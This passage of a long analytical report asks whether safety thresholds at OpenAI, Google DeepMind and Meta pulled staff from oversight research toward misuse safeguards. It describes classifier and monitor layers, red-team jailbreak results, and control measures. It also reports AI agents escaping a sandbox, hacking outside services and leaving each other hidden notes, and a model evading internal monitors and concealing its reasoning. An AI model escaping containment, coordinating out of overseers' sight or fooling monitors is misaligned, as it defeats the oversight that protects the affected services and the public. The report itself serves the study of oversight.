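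John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, according to Fortune (2024). He may have meant that he couldn't do enough alignment research at OpenAI, though managers who miss technical work often say similar things. Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, left in October and cited limits on what he could publish. OpenAI broke up his team and spread its members around the company. Since they worked on policy, this had little or no effect on oversight research. Rosie Campbell, who had been on Brundage's team, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research to products, according to NeuronFeed.

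Some people who left may have kept quiet. Kahn reports that under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose their equity if they criticised the company, and that this was one reason his sources wanted anonymity. But Leike and Kokotajlo still accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in general, and neither made the more minor complaint that they had been made to build classifiers.

### The team that grew

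Lilian Weng led Safety Systems until she left in November 2024. In her farewell note, she wrote that the team had more than 80 people, including scientists, engineers and policy experts. That is about five times Kokotajlo's figure for the remaining AGI safety staff, but he was counting people who did a certain kind of work, while she was counting members of one team. Some people may be in both counts.

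The total of 80 also doesn't show how many people Safety Systems hired. The team took over work from the old trust and safety division, and OpenAI wrote in a job advertisement that it built on "many years of our practical alignment work", so some of its members were already at the company in 2023 under a different team name. Without a figure for the end of 2023, the growth in 2024 can only be inferred from the team's size and recruiting.

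Weng wrote in her note that the company had asked her to bring its safety work together in one team after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before it published its thresholds. Safety Systems also had plenty of work unrelated to weapons. The same advertisement sought an engineer to build systems that detect abuse and protect users, which any service of ChatGPT's size needs. The Preparedness Framework may have added to the demand, but it can't have created the team.

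### Timing and motive

The dates seem to count against the diversion claim. In April 2025, eleven months after Superalignment ended, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. So when OpenAI closed the team, it had no model that needed the heavier protections for biology.

That isn't decisive, because OpenAI could have been preparing early, as Anthropic was. But if it had closed Superalignment for that reason, there would probably be some sign of it in spring 2024, such as oversight researchers being reassigned to biology safeguards or a leader explaining that preparation had to come first.

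The closest thing to such a trace is the reply to Leike from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints in full. They wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", and listed the Preparedness Framework and better abuse monitoring among the company's achievements. Kahn read this as a turn towards testing the models OpenAI was then developing and away from theoretical work on much stronger ones. If that's right, the leadership did prefer the kind of safety work that Safety Systems and Preparedness did. But Altman and Brockman also named scalable oversight as a hard problem that OpenAI had to solve, and promised to continue research "targeting different timescales".

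What happened to the compute pledge is better evidence of diversion. In 2024, members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% pledge and, if not, what share it was actually devoting to safety research. According to NDTV, Altman wrote on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the commitment it had made the previous July. He didn't say what share OpenAI had used so far.

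Altman's wording was broader than OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which expected many teams to contribute but promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The announcement described the new effort as an addition to existing work on misuse and the safety of current models like ChatGPT. A chip that runs a misuse classifier can therefore count towards the 20% under Altman's wording, but not under the original. This means OpenAI could meet the restated pledge while devoting very little compute to oversight research, and outsiders would have no way of telling. Altman restated the pledge after Superalignment had closed, so the change can't explain the closure, but it would make it easier for safeguards to crowd out oversight research later.

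### Where the remaining researchers went

OpenAI told its critics that the research continued and that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them "cloistered", as Holmes puts it in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The argument for this is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training the models can influence those models earlier. The drawback is that they then answer to managers whose main job is to make the models more capable.

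Kokotajlo, who had no reason to favour the company, partly confirms its version. He said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in 2026 that other teams were doing "some of that research". Kolter was a friendly witness and still claimed only "some", so a good deal of the research may have stopped.

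Some of the work went to Safety Systems, or at least similar work grew up there. OpenAI advertised for a researcher to join a Safety Oversight Research team there, working on scalable oversight, human-AI collaboration and robustness. The team was to develop ways to detect misuse and misalignment, and to use them on the models OpenAI had released. This supports OpenAI's reply, because oversight research still had a team and a budget. But diversion to other work would also be hardest to see there, because a researcher on such a team could spend most of a year on jailbreaks without changing jobs.

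Even so, there is a limit to how much this could matter beside the resignations. About 14 people left. If half of the 16 who stayed had switched half their time to safeguards, the loss would be

8 × 0.5 = 4 FTE.

The transfers would match the departures only if 14 of the 16 had completely abandoned their old work, which contradicts what Kokotajlo said about them. Showing diversion on a scale that mattered would require the names of the 25 people OpenAI reassigned in May 2024, the teams they joined, and what they published over the next year or so.

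Later events don't settle the question either. OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the successor to Superalignment, and disbanded it in February 2026 after 16 months. But OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists recent studies of whether a model's written reasoning is useful for oversight, and of how models reason about being monitored. So the company was doing oversight research in 2026, when its safety staff had grown to about 200. This research is weak evidence about the summer of 2024, since new hires could have done all of it. One listed item describes monitors that read a model's internal activity to catch forbidden behaviour as it happens, and OpenAI presents them as tools for "safety and alignment" together.

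## OpenAI's safeguards for biology and cyber risk, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, a little over a year after closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as needing the protections required by its capability thresholds. Fourteen months later, the company released a model at the higher of its two danger levels. Between these releases, it built safeguards for biology and then for hacking, reorganised its safety staff several times, and paused part of its training after its own models broke into another company's systems.

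### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three abilities. Its High level marks a large increase in an existing danger, and its Critical level marks a new kind of danger.

| | High | What OpenAI must have at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat with no human involved |
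| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on them |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a good mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

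If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three areas, it must "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. As of April 2025 it had not specified one, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, unlike its biology threshold, creates work for people who watch the model itself as well as for people who stop users from misusing it. This is because a model that is good at hacking might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitors that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. On paper, this gave OpenAI a reason to pay for oversight, one that Anthropic's biology threshold did not provide.

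The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The same person is responsible for providing the resources, but the framework sets no budget or staff numbers. Its closest equivalent is for self-improvement, where OpenAI says it should have made significant progress on large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches the High threshold.

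OpenAI may also lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that blocking an answer does little good if people can get it elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That would be easy if the other system were an open-weight model, which has hardly any safeguards once people have downloaded it. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its policy six months earlier. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, the model that later reached Critical.

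### How the biology safeguards work

OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High capability threshold. It had already applied early versions of the safeguards to o3, which was below the threshold, and had used them to fix problems in its human review.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the next month. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but each recent model had been slightly more capable than the last, so OpenAI decided to treat this one as if it had reached the High capability threshold. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Opus 4 two months before. In the system card, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need to probe the model for weeks or months, so the safeguards are meant to wear the attacker down and get them banned.

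The safeguards use the same written classification of biological content. "Weaponization" covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. High-risk dual-use biology covers detailed help with designing, altering or growing a biological agent that can reproduce itself. A vaccine researcher might also need this help. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations.

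OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every weaponization request and never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use topics. Red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety wrote prompts meant to get around this training. ChatGPT agent answered 87.9% of them safely, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered 92.1% safely.

A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation is about biology. OpenAI set it to catch at least 95% of biology content, and in testing it caught 96.0% (its recall). Its precision was 73.7%, meaning about a quarter of what it passed on was not about biology. These mistakes use extra computing power, but users don't notice them.

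The conversation then goes to a reasoning monitor, a model that works through a problem before answering. It classifies the answer and determines whether the user may see it. On a test set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version, its recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7%. Anthropic's later design also starts with a check that uses less compute, but that check screens for harm, while OpenAI's screens by subject. Any biology student's homework should therefore reach OpenAI's reasoning monitor.

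If the layers failed independently, the share of expert attack prompts that got a dangerous answer from ChatGPT agent would be

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. That is a rough guide at best. The figures come from three different test sets, the monitor's set was unusually hard, and a prompt confusing enough to fool the model may well fool the monitor too. But even at 2.4%, somebody free to try fifty times would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

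OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find users who repeatedly try to get around its safeguards. It bans these users, watches for them returning under new accounts, and may tell the police in extreme cases. OpenAI tested this system with two days of red-team traffic. Every active red-teamer was queued for high-risk review, and the user operations team banned their accounts. A real attacker would probably be more patient and harder to spot than a red-teamer trying to score as highly as possible.

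Enforcement is harder when OpenAI sells a model to other software companies, because it may see only the developer's account and not the person typing. GPT-5 was the first High-capability model it sold this way. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole app. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests and the developer won't use the identifier, it may revoke the developer's access.

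### What 500 hours of red-teaming found

Sixteen outside experts with biosafety-relevant PhDs attacked ChatGPT agent before its release. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the gaps behind these or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing.

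For GPT-5, OpenAI contracted 19 red-teamers with biology PhDs, who spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI thought only three of the reports contained information practically useful for making a weapon, and it says the monitor would have blocked those. FAR.AI spent another 80 hours and found one possible way past every layer, but the answers obtained that way were much worse. The UK institute found a jailbreak that evaded all the layers, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. OpenAI says anyone developing that attack would have set off many flags and eventually been banned.

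The published hours come to

40 + 380 + 80 = 500,

about three months of full-time work for one person. OpenAI gives no hours for the sixteen experts, for the UK institute, or for the security company Gray Swan, whose platform attracted 28,367 attempts on GPT-5. The real total is therefore higher, perhaps much higher. Anthropic's first bounty programme alone took an estimated 4,720 hours.

Outside reactions to the result were mixed. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. The forum post *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* describes the training and the monitor as moderately robust, but warns that sophisticated attackers may do better than the tests suggest. It also criticizes OpenAI for never making clear how its test scores translate into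 risk. The two assessments are compatible, since NTI mainly praised OpenAI's caution and openness, while the post mainly addressed the strength of the evidence.

### Which jobs the layers create

OpenAI gives no headcount for this work, but its documents mention many of the people involved. The last column of the table is inference.

| Layer | People OpenAI mentions | Others it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
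| Training the model to refuse | Biologists with master's degrees and PhDs, who help create and check evaluation data | Researchers who train models |
| Topic classifier and reasoning monitor | Biology experts who label test cases | Machine-learning engineers; policy staff to maintain the categories |
| Account enforcement | User operations staff; experts on biological threats | Investigators; engineers for the review tools |
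| Fixing jailbreaks | A rapid remediation team | Engineers on call |
| Red-teaming | Outside biologists, specialist firms, government testers | Staff to run the tests and judge the reports |

Most of the jobs in the middle column call for biology or operations experience, so hiring for them takes nothing from oversight research. The only people who might be diverted from it are those who train the model and build the monitor. But their work overlaps with oversight research, since a reasoning model that judges another model's answers is close to what oversight researchers are trying to build. OpenAI probably did most of the work of inventing the monitors for the first release, since it reused them for GPT-5 without testing them again.

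OpenAI is preparing for a model to reach the Critical threshold in biology, which none has done yet. By September 2026 it was developing four detailed scenarios and had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Thresholds are meant to prompt this kind of early preparation, and at this stage much of the expertise is coming from outside the company.

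### Hacking and vetted access

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of security puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it lacked definitive evidence the model could fully automate attacks and was taking a precautionary approach.

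Like the biology safeguards, the cyber safeguards include refusal training, automated monitoring and enforcement, but they depend much more on knowing who the user is. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, but thousands of security professionals look for flaws in software every day. On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced a vetting scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

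The scheme began with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI later expanded it to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Those users could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse software without its source code. Automating the checks reduces the staff needed. Checking, say, 3,000 applicants by hand at an hour each would have taken one employee more than a year and a half.

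OpenAI gave its later models more layers of safeguards. The system card for GPT-5.5 lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and testing by the UK institute among the company's cyber safeguards. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probes do. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, and the monitors consider more of the user's history for those accounts.

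At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with others to follow through Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for defenders. OpenAI accepted that this would block some legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. It was also running a rapid-response programme around the clock. Keeping a single post filled at all hours takes at least

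168 / 40 = 4.2

full-time staff, before holidays or sickness, and this cost continues as long as the model is on sale.

### The reorganisations of 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year, and by February 2026 it had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The salary suggests that the company badly wanted someone to run its work on capability thresholds, but it doesn't show how large the team was.

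OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team the same month. The company had about 200 safety staff in 2026, some working on issues such as the mental-health harms behind lawsuits against it. Even if all seven had researched oversight full-time, losing them would have cut the safety staff by about 3.5%.

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety work back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior people in existing teams took over responsibility for biology, cyber and other risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed in a narrower role focused on AI systems that improve themselves.

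OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. TNW points out that the newspaper had described largely the same arrangement, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call it a disbanding. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

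As with Superalignment, there is a case for putting specialists beside the engineers, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But with a central team, it is clear who should say that a model is too dangerous, and TNW notes that this judgement now belongs to people inside the teams shipping the product. The process kept working after the reported change. OpenAI announced about a week later that Astra might be Critical, and the Safety Advisory Group still made its recommendation before the release.

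The change may have moved biology and cyber specialists closer to the people who build safeguards, but without headcounts from before and after, outsiders cannot tell whether either kind of work gained or lost staff.

### The August 2026 slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that staff did not know existed. OpenAI told reporters that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the workloads it considered riskiest.

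OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let individual workloads resume as it made them safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet new security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

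OpenAI set out its changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, and the company restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model on 3 September.

Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. It is less clear whether the company fully followed its own rule. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard of protection, but smaller Astra runs continued. OpenAI could argue that it specified the new controls on the same day it said Astra might be Critical, and allowed only work that met them to continue. But in April 2025 it had expected to define the standard in advance. Instead, it wrote the requirements when the model was nearly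 finished, and then judged for itself whether the model met them.

### What moved to monitoring, alignment and containment

The 18 August statement gives no staff figures. It does give some idea of where computing power and effort went.

The monitoring system starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

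That 20% is not comparable with the 20% OpenAI promised Superalignment in 2023, which was a share of all the compute it had secured by then. Suppose that 30 of every 100 units of its compute go on inference that it monitors. Monitoring would then take

30 × 0.20 = 6 units.

Under the looser wording Altman gave the Senate in 2024, those six units could count towards the pledge.

OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning and improving the reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. It was also moving safety and alignment workloads to the new secure systems before other work. That priority matters when computing is short, and Leike's team had complained in 2024 of not getting it. Containment meant isolating workloads from each other and from the internet, which OpenAI said took substantial engineering work and delayed its research.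 Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitors.

Altman had a strong incentive to describe the response as generous, and he said only "a lot" without giving a figure. Still, his remark is consistent with the statement's specific commitments, which are demanding enough that the company would be unlikely to announce them just to look good.

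### Whether the Critical threshold pulled effort towards oversight

Here a danger threshold seems to have directed resources towards, rather than away from, overseeing AI systems. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began monitoring all of the model's work with tools, in addition to the training and evaluation runs it already monitored, and cited the threshold as the reason. It also introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before wider use by its own staff.

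Much of the rest probably came from the hacking incident. OpenAI named both as causes, along with fast progress in its own research, and told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the first restrictions came immediately after the attack, before the company had any finding about Astra. Anthropic also put more work into monitoring and security after its models broke into real systems, although its policy by then had no cyber threshold. An alarming incident can evidently lead a company to add safeguards even when no threshold requires them.

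OpenAI had been releasing models rated High for cyber capability since February, and its framework already called for safeguards at that level against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. The agents still went unnoticed for months, possibly because they were running an evaluation, which may not have counted as internal use. If so, the safeguards required at the High level did not cover the setting where the trouble started.

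In its 18 August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical, so this part of the extension can't be due to the Critical rating alone.

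Running monitors is also a different task from working out how to oversee stronger models, which is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. Astra did better in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, where Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. But on 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Research will be needed to develop better monitors for models that can hide their reasoning.

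The monitoring may also compete with that research for people. If OpenAI kept one dedicated person on duty at all hours in each of the three teams it pages, it would need

3 × 4.2 = 12.6

full-time staff. The real figure is probably lower, because people on call do other work between alerts. But the staff best able to tell in half an hour whether a model is misbehaving or has merely set off a false alarm are likely to include oversight researchers, and every alert takes them away from what they were studying.

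## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: thresholds with different staffing

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote down danger thresholds and both ended up with sizeable safeguards teams, but two companies are too few to show that a written threshold is enough to make a company hire. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among twelve companies. If a threshold were enough, all three should have hired too. The public evidence about their staffing is fairly good for Google DeepMind and poor for the other two.

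### A team older than the thresholds

Google DeepMind has had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence since 2016, eight years before it published its Frontier Safety Framework. In August 2024 the team reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. A reader asked how big that made it, and a team member replied that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on whom one counted. The two rates compound to

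1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90,

so the team had nearly doubled since the start of 2023, when it would have had about 16 to 26 people.

All of the 2023 growth came before Google had a framework, so the thresholds can't fully explain it. Growth sped up in 2024, when the team grew 37% in under eight months, a rate of more than 60% a year. Google published the framework in the middle of that period. The faster growth is consistent with thresholds leading to hiring, but also with Google simply spending more on AI of every kind.

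The growth figures combine two parts of the team. AGI Alignment did oversight and interpretability research, while Frontier Safety developed the framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. The team gave no separate growth rates for them. The count of 30 to 50 people excluded those working on present-day safety or resistance to attacks, and a different team, Gemini Safety, trained Google's current models to behave safely. The count therefore probably leaves out most of the people Google hired to build misuse filters.

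This small team also led work on the framework across Google, so safety staff there developed the thresholds, at least at first. Anthropic, where Dave Orr went after helping to lead the team, instead created safety jobs because of its thresholds.

Rohin Shah, another of the leaders, wrote in *AGI Safety & Alignment @ Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025) that people were by far the team's biggest bottleneck. He expected a staff increase of up to about 25% to be roughly ten times as valuable as the same percentage increase in computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, complained that it couldn't get enough chips. If Shah was right, lending two researchers from a team of 40 to a safeguards project would have hurt the team's work far more than lending 5% of its chips.

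But Shah also said that team members mostly chose their own projects, as long as they could convince him the work might help and find enough collaborators. Frontier Safety assigned tasks somewhat more often. Since oversight researchers mostly chose their own work, managers were unlikely to order them onto classifiers, although they could still decide to move.

### When Gemini models set off the alerts

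Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, its name for a danger threshold, so that staff have time to act. When a model reaches an alert threshold, they estimate how close it is to the critical level, sometimes with outside experts, and draw up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

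Google DeepMind faces heavier requirements when a model reaches a critical level for misuse. It must develop and test safeguards, which may include monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching and identity checks, and write a safety case. A governance body must accept the remaining risk before the company can release the model widely. Staff may consider other companies' models when judging that risk. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk, which also gives it less reason to hire safeguards staff.

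By November 2025, several Gemini models had set off alerts, but Google had not found that any had reached a critical level, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

| Model | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert reached | No alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert reached | Alert reached; Google at first could not rule out the critical level, then decided the model was below it |
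| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert reached | No alert under revised rules; safeguards kept |

Google based the cyber alert on 12 hard hacking challenges, each testing a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google then tried Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish, and the model solved none. The second result is a good reason to think the model was below the critical level, but it gives little indication of how far below, because a model that nearly finishes an attack scores the same as one that fails at the first step.

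The weapons decision is easier to criticise because it followed a change of method. In September 2025 Google began estimating the extra real-world harm a model would cause, where before it had looked mainly at what the model could do. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the new method, although it beat Deep Think on a benchmark about cloning DNA and did about as well on a virology test. A critic could say that Google had raised the threshold, but Google did not use the change to drop its safeguards against weapons misuse on Gemini 3 Pro.

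Some of the preparation came before the alerts. In February 2025, Shah hoped the team would have misuse safeguards by the end of the year, along with a sketch of a safety case that it could complete quickly once a dangerous capability appeared. The Gemini 2.5 models set off the alerts in the following months. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) credit the framework with getting Google to start on safeguards well before it needed them. They and their colleagues wrote much of the framework, so they have the same interest in its success as Karnofsky has in Anthropic's policy.

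People outside the alignment team did a lot of the threshold work. A contractor helped write the hacking challenges, and security experts judged the results. Partner teams at Google developed the tests of whether Gemini can manipulate people, including a study with 610 participants. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of how much language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work. Shah and Farquhar write that the alignment team did much of the frontier safety work in 2024, and that by 2026 Google had spread it across "a huge number of teams".

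By then Google was also vetting customers. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defence tools. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of defenders in that programme (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on account enforcement, trusted access and safeguards that run while people use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI need staff for these jobs, and Google presumably does too, though no headcount is public.

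### What happened to debate and interpretability

Under the August 2024 post, a commenter asked why the alignment team didn't do more practical safety work, such as red-teaming and defending released models. A team member answered that other teams did this work, and guessed that focusing only on it would slow the alignment team's research about tenfold, because most practical safety work has little to do with misalignment. They wanted to do some of it, but not as the main job, "at least while models are still not that capable".

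As an illustration, suppose 10 researchers out of 40 had switched to practical work full time. If each then contributed a tenth as much to research on misalignment, the team would have lost

10 × 0.9 = 9 FTE,

nearly a quarter of its research. The tenfold figure is one person's guess, and the 10 researchers are invented.

By July 2026 the models were much more capable, and Shah and Farquhar say the team was concentrating more on getting its work into production, in a period they call the "midgame". The interpretability researchers are the closest example of diversion. In 2024 they worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. They tried these on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere, including to probes, which they helped Google build into its live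 defences against misuse.

Shah and Farquhar say the framework was particularly useful for the probes, because installing them took a long time and required changes to many parts of Google's systems. At Google, as at Anthropic, a threshold policy therefore helped move safety researchers to misuse detection. Google probably gave up less than Anthropic did, since its researchers were leaving a method that had disappointed them.

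The team's Deep Alignment researchers also moved towards the product, for reasons unrelated to weapons thresholds. The team used to avoid safety problems in the current Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks today's models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over to those later ones.

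Oversight research continued under the name "amplified oversight". In 2024 the team had tested debate with a weaker AI system as the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the debate did not make it more accurate. The team blamed the judges more than the arguments and planned to train better judges. In 2026 the subteam was spending most of its effort on further debate experiments, which it had not yet published. A count of papers would therefore overstate how much Google had cut back.

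The published theory concerns a trick that a dishonest debater can use. It breaks a false conclusion into, say, 100 plausible steps with a mistake hidden somewhere among them, and an honest opponent who has to name the bad step can't find it. In the team's newer version, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each step a probability instead. If it gives every step 99%, and the steps stand or fall independently, the chance that the whole argument holds is

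0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To defend its argument, the dishonest debater has to say which of those probabilities is unreasonable. It can't, because it has made the steps too obscure for even itself to follow. This research is about overseeing much stronger AI systems and has no obvious use in a misuse classifier, so the fact that it continued is evidence that research wasn't diverted wholesale to safeguards.

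The most direct sign of strain is in a footnote to the team's second recruitment post, *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* (2026). The team says it has less flexibility than it used to in hiring excellent people and adapting the work to them, because it has taken on more ongoing responsibilities. It expects to put a growing share of its effort into applying its research, mostly to aligning Gemini and to AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned. It also promises to keep investing in amplified oversight. Neither 2026 post gives a headcount, so the growing share doesn't show whether the number of oversight researchers is changing.

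The team also says in the post that it has probably made the opposite mistake, starting useful work on present systems late because it focused on future ones.

One of Google's thresholds directly creates work for oversight researchers. In April 2026 the company introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe risks than the critical levels. One applies to a model that understands its own situation and can hide its actions well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use, and if it is too high, add protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The alignment team developed the tests for these abilities. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of the 11 tests on situational awareness and 1 of the 4 on stealth. The alignment team and Google's security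 teams have since built monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally.

### Meta and models that anyone can download

Since METR compiled its list, Meta has published the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which is fuller than its earlier Frontier AI Framework. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks and with provisions on losing control of a model. Meta also runs bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The institute still recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit the framework.

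A policy like this creates different jobs at a company that releases its models' weights, as Meta did with its Llama family. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, just as someone who stole them could. Meta publishes classifiers that other developers can run alongside its models, but someone planning an attack would leave them out.

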